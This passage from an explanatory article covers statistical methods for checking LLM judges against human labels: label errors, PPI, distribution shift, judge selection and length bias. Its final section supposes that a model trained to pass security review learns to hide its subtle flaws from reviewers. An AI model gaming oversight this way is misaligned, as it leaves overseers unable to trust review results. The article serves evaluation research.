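| Adults | 45 | 855 |

A third of the people in the teen version would then be adults. Minors would make up only 1.4% of the people in the adult version, even though the system had missed 12% of all minors. Applying safeguards in doubtful cases means fewer minors are missed but more adults are put in the wrong group.

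Appeals can't show how many minors the system misses. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version have a reason to prove their age, so OpenAI learns about those mistakes. It learns hardly anything about minors placed in the adult version, who have no reason to appeal. A company has a similar problem when people check only the conversations its judge flagged.

Predicted age is also a poor variable for comparing outcomes between teenagers and adults. If harmful conversations were rarer among users predicted to be teenagers, the safeguards might be working, or teenagers might be asking for different things. It could also be that the system uses topics to predict age and so puts certain kinds of conversation in the adult group.

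### Checking the guesses means collecting true attributes

To measure how often it misjudges users' ages, OpenAI would need to know the real ages of a random sample of users, including those it treats as adults. Estimating a 12% miss rate to within 2 points takes a sample of about 1,000 minors. If a tenth of users are minors, about 10,000 randomly chosen people would have to prove their age. They would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but each would have to hand over sensitive information, and most would not have asked for anything in return.

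Proton, which has a commercial interest because it sells privacy products, objects that adults may have to give identity data to a third party to regain full access. It argues that this is hard to justify when OpenAI hasn't shown that its age prediction and safeguards work reliably. The objection has some force, but OpenAI can't show how well age prediction works without learning some users' true ages.

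The same conflict arises with race. Xin and colleagues point out that rules meant to ensure fairness often restrict the data needed to test for it, and that customers may not want to share such data. They suggest, as one option, that a trusted third party could hold people's true attributes and run the comparison without revealing them to the company. Persona already does part of this for age. It checks a user's selfie or ID, deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. For an audit, it could instead report how often OpenAI's predictions were wrong across the whole sample, so OpenAI wouldn't need to learn anyone's age.

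A third party would reduce the loss of privacy but couldn't make people take part. Teenagers who lied about their age would probably be the least willing to prove their real age, so a voluntary sample would make the system look better than it is. Accounts linked to a parent would give OpenAI some users who are known to be minors, but teenagers whose parents supervise their accounts may use ChatGPT differently from those who are hiding their age. Offering payment, reporting how many people refused and calculating how high the error rate could be among them would help, but none would fully replace a random sample in which nearly everyone answers.

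## What if the trusted labels are wrong, unrepresentative or missing?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects for the judge's average disagreement with the human reviewers. As the sample grows, the estimate converges on the rate the reviewers would find if they labelled everything. That rate equals the true one only if the reviewers' mistakes cancel out.

Suppose the company's reviewers miss a fifth of harmful conversations and make no other mistakes. They would find harm in 4% of traffic instead of 5%, and PPI would converge on 4% with any judge. Even a perfect judge would flag 5% of conversations, and the correction would subtract the extra percentage point as false alarms. More human labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

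Careless mistakes don't cancel out when harm is rare. If the true rate of harm were 5% and reviewers flipped 2% of their labels at random, they would report a rate of 6.8%, because most of the flips would label harmless conversations as harmful.

Duan and Pelger show that if errors on a rating scale average zero, they leave an estimated average unbiased but shrink a regression coefficient when the noisy label is the explanatory variable. An analyst with two independent labels for some items can estimate the noise and correct for it. Errors that the reference labels share with the AI labels are harder to correct, because the analyst cannot detect them from the data. When Duan and Pelger simulated such a shared bias, their 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 0.3% of the time, although they still reliably contained the coefficient implied by the faulty reference labels.

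### A medical benchmark with faulty answers

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and scripts then computed the reference answer. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the 1,047 test answers without seeing the originals. They ran it five times on each question and generally kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed.

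This gave 887 new answers, 220 of which differed from the original by more than 5%. Gemini classified another 66 questions as having no computable answer. At least 27% of the test answers are therefore probably wrong or impossible to compute. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice.

Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, with one physician per case. Their answers matched the original labels in 20% of cases and the new labels in 74%. Because Ye and colleagues chose cases with large disagreements, the 20% doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole benchmark. The 27% estimate depends mainly on one AI model, which could misread a scoring rule the same way in all five runs.

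To see how the errors affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, varying only which answers earned the reward.

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases, marked against physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases, marked against Gemini's new answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The 13.5-point gap in the first row is the better evidence that training on the new labels made the model more accurate, because physicians set the standard, though it comes from cases where the choice of label mattered most. The second test is broader, but it favours the model trained on Gemini's answers because Gemini also supplied the answer key. On three related medical tests, the advantage was only about 1 point.

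The faulty answers also distorted evaluation, making frontier models look 16 to 23 points less accurate than they did under the revised answers. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found and fixed more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. Giving models the formula for each score as well raised the accuracy of two of them from about 52% to between 81% and 85%. The benchmark therefore seems to test formula recall and arithmetic more than clinical reasoning, and correcting its answers wouldn't change that.

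### Human labels made with AI help

People who do labelling tasks online may ask a chatbot for the answer. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used LLMs for their tasks.

Suppose 40% of the company's human labels came from reviewers who copied the verdict of a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the judge. The human labels would then average 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 11.6%, or 7.6%, and PPI would converge on that figure. The judge would also look better than it is, because its agreement with the human labels would rise from 91.4% to 94.8%. A developer who sees unusually high agreement should check how the reviewers worked.

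Hiding the AI's answers from reviewers helps, but doesn't stop them from consulting another model. Duan and Pelger avoided this problem in their study of news headlines by having one author label all 11,889 headlines without seeing any model's output. Their results therefore depend on one person's reading of the news, and they acknowledge that this person labelled old headlines with the benefit of hindsight.

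### When there is no single right answer

Reviewers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 30% of people think a comment is clearly toxic, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 40% think either answer is reasonable. If the form allows only yes or no, the share of yeses could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how that 40% choose. A majority vote turns the votes into one *gold label*, and a judge that resolves the same ambiguity differently is marked wrong.

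In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared ways to choose an LLM judge by having five commercial LLMs rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge that looked best under the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. They suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it.

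Disagreement also changes the meaning of θ. As Guerdan and colleagues point out, PPI usually treats a single person's rating of each item as the gold label. An estimate of 5% could then mean that everyone considers 5% of conversations harmful, or that a fifth of people object to each of 25% of conversations:

| Rule for calling a conversation harmful | Everyone objects to 5% | A fifth of people object to 25% |
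|---|---|---|
| Average of single ratings | 5% | 5% |
| Most people object | 5% | 0% |
| At least a fifth of people object | 5% | 25% |

The company can tell these situations apart only by having several people rate the same conversations. It must also decide how to combine the ratings and whose ratings count. For example, if a minority is the likely target of the harm, a majority vote could hide most of it.

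### When the trusted sample no longer matches current use

Accurate labels can still mislead if they come from an unrepresentative set of conversations. In the earlier example, which had equal numbers of short and long conversations, the judge overstated harm by 3.6 points in the short ones and 9.6 in the long ones, an average of 6.6.

Now suppose that long conversations grow to 90% of traffic. The judge flags 14%, and subtracting the old average error of 6.6 points gives 7.4%, although the true rate is still 5%. To correct for the shift, the company can weight each trusted label by the *density ratio*:

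share of such conversations in current traffic / their share in the trusted sample.

Long conversations get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and short ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted error is 9 points, and 14 − 9 gives the correct 5%. The weighting reduces precision, since the 500 labels are now only about as informative as 305 equally weighted ones. It also assumes that the judge's average error within each kind of conversation hasn't changed.

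Reweighting can't correct for a group with no examples in the trusted sample. Suppose a new feature accounts for 10% of traffic and nobody has checked any of its conversations. Their density ratio would be 0.1/0, which is undefined. If 5% of the other conversations are harmful, they contribute 4.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The new feature's conversations could add between 0 and 10 points, so the company knows only that the overall rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

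AI agents are particularly prone to this problem because they can take very different routes through a task. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three judges that assessed web agents. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Run length may not be the cause, but the pattern helps explain Fiedler's finding that error rates measured on one model can be misleading for another.

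The error can be large. Suppose a developer measures a judge's sensitivity as 0.85 and its specificity as 0.90 on short runs. Another agent succeeds 60% of the time but takes longer routes, on which the judge's sensitivity is only 0.45 and its specificity is still 0.90. The judge would accept 31% of this agent's runs, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would estimate its success rate at 28%.

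Ameur and colleagues found the same problem in a partly simulated comparison of four agents. Using one shared correction produced biases of up to 24.5 points, even when the average error rates were measured perfectly, and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Having people check a random sample of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.3 points.

Sorting runs into finer categories is a poor substitute for such checks. Ameur and colleagues used 48 categories based on length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five labelled successes and five failures in each. With 600 trusted labels, only 21% of an agent's runs fell into categories that met this requirement, and with 4,800 only 80% did. Even then, the average error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people checked a random 12% of the new runs.

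Trusted labels can also be less varied than their number suggests. In another simulation by Ameur and colleagues, eight equally good systems worked on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. An analysis that treated all 400 tasks as independent wrongly found a difference between systems 19% of the time. Treating each project as one unit reduced the false-positive rate to 3.5%.

### Choosing among many judges with one set of labels

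Developers often try many prompts or models and keep the one that agrees best with the trusted labels. Suppose they test 50 judges on 100 labels, and each judge has a true accuracy of 85%. If the judges make independent errors, the best score will typically be about 92%. That score is partly luck, and the chosen judge will be right only about 85% of the time on other items. PPI measures the judge's errors on the same 100 items, so its correction will tend to be too small.

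The simplest solution is to choose the judge with one set of labels and measure its errors with another. Cross-fitting, used earlier to estimate λ, uses the labels more efficiently. Duan and Pelger apply it to prompt tuning, measuring each judge's errors on items that were not used to choose it.

An analyst may want to try many rules, such as "count a text as toxic if two particular models agree", and use whichever gives the most informative result. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, recommend fixing the list of rules in advance and calculating limits on the rules' accuracy that hold for all of them at once. With 20 rules, one simple way to do this is to use a 99.75% interval for each rule instead of a 95% one, which makes each interval about one and a half times as wide.

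### What a judge's comparisons can't reveal

Without any trusted labels, a developer who tries to remove a known bias statistically may be unable to separate it from real differences in quality. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. We would see the same rate if the long answer were better by 1 and the judge had no length bias, if the answers were equally good and the judge added 1 for length, or if the long answer were worse by 1 and the judge added 2.

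Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's comparisons alone cannot separate its preference for longer answers from the answers' quality, no matter how many comparisons or answers there are. If x is an answer's length and c is the strength of the judge's preference for length, adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c changes none of the predictions. In tests with real judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

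Statistical software will still produce an estimate, because the analyst has to specify a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. The usual prior treats quality as unrelated to length, so the model attributes any link between length and winning to bias.

The correction works when the assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which extra words added nothing, and measured what share of the five best answers each judge's ranking recovered. The correction raised this share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges. It made no difference for most frontier judges, whose rankings already recovered all five.

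On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to be better. Removing the effect of length therefore discarded real information about quality, and the share of top summaries recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43. That result comes from only 20 articles, but we would expect from the proof that the correction fails when length reflects quality.

A few trusted comparisons can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues apply it only if it agrees with those comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule is also cautious, and even with 40 comparisons it applied the correction in only 59% of the sets where length was irrelevant to quality.

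Developers who control the answers can instead show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. The judge's preference between them then shows how length affects its judgments. This method also requires an assumption, that the added words make the answer neither better nor worse.

### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

The same problem affects a simple rate. If the company knew only that its judge flagged 11.6% of conversations, it could be that none were harmful and every flag was a false alarm, or that all were harmful and the judge missed most of them. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that, without outside information, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models the analyst uses. Assuming that harmful items are flagged at least as often as harmless ones doesn't narrow the range, because the flags could still be unrelated to harm.

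Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity do narrow it. If the judge catches at least a share a of harmful conversations and passes at least a share b of harmless ones, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

where p is the flag rate. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.90, the company's true rate lies between 1.8% and 15.5%. Even if it used the judge's actual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.92 as minimums, the range would be 3.9% to 14.5%. It stays wide because a minimum allows the judge to be better than that, and a judge with no false alarms would imply much more harm.

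With several judges, an analyst can calculate a range for each and keep only the part where all the ranges overlap. This requires recording which model gave which answer. In a test on toxic text with three LLMs, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer got a range about half as wide as the one they got from vote counts alone.

The minimums usually come from a trusted sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to estimate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the values within those ranges that best fit all the human and AI labels. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Treating items separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

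If a fixed assumption about the judge's errors is slightly wrong, it biases the estimate, and more data won't remove that bias. For rare outcomes, the false-alarm rate matters most. Shen and colleagues' formula implies that, at the company's 5% rate of harm, a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity.

### Checking labels without a human benchmark

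Hansen's paper, published by the US Federal Reserve, proposes a way to test an LLM's labels without human labels. The LLM labels a text, for example as negative news. It then writes many new texts to fit that label, and software measures how similar they are in meaning to the original. The label passes if the original resembles these texts about as closely as they resemble one another.

Two further checks guard against circular reasoning. When the model labels the texts it wrote, it must usually give each one the label it was written for, and texts written for different labels must differ clearly. These checks catch some badly defined tasks. When Hansen asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to use five levels of sentiment instead of three, it gave the label "mostly negative" to only 5% to 7% of the texts it had written to be mostly negative.

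The test was run on two samples of 100 financial sentences each. In the sample where human raters had agreed with one another, 92% of the model's labels matched the human ones and 82% passed the test. In the sample where raters had often disagreed, 65% matched and 68% passed. Some labels passed even though people disagreed with them. Hansen argues that the model had noticed implications for share prices that the raters missed, but the test can't establish who was right.

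Hansen acknowledges that the test misses labelling and writing errors that exactly offset each other, but considers them unlikely. They seem more likely when a model has learned a concept wrongly. If it treats all medical advice as harmful, it may write medical advice when asked for harmful text, label it harmful and pass every check. The test also fails for content that a model can identify but refuses to write, such as hate speech, which rules out many uses in safety monitoring. The test is better suited to finding unclear labelling tasks than to replacing the trusted sample.

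### Tasks that people can't judge reliably

As models improve, reviewers may be unable to tell whether a long argument is sound or a program contains a hidden security flaw. The trusted label could then be an outcome that appears later, the verdict of experts with much more time, or the known answer to a problem designed for the purpose. Each is a proxy for the truth, and a confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how accurate that proxy is.

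Suppose reviewers find security flaws in 3% of the programs an AI writes, and every flaw they report is real. PPI can estimate very precisely what share of all the AI's programs these reviewers would reject. The developer could estimate how many flaws they miss by planting one flaw in each of 200 other programs. If the reviewers find 120, their sensitivity is about 60%, which implies a true rate of 3%/0.6, or 5%. Allowing for sampling error in the 200 planted flaws gives a range of roughly 4.5% to 5.6%.

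That range assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If the AI's own flaws are subtler and reviewers catch only 30% of them, the true rate is 10%. Training can create this gap, because a model rewarded for passing review may learn to avoid only the flaws that reviewers notice. If a developer can justify only the claim that reviewers catch at least 30% of real flaws, they can conclude that the rate is between 3% and 10%. Without such a minimum, they can conclude only that the rate is at least 3%.
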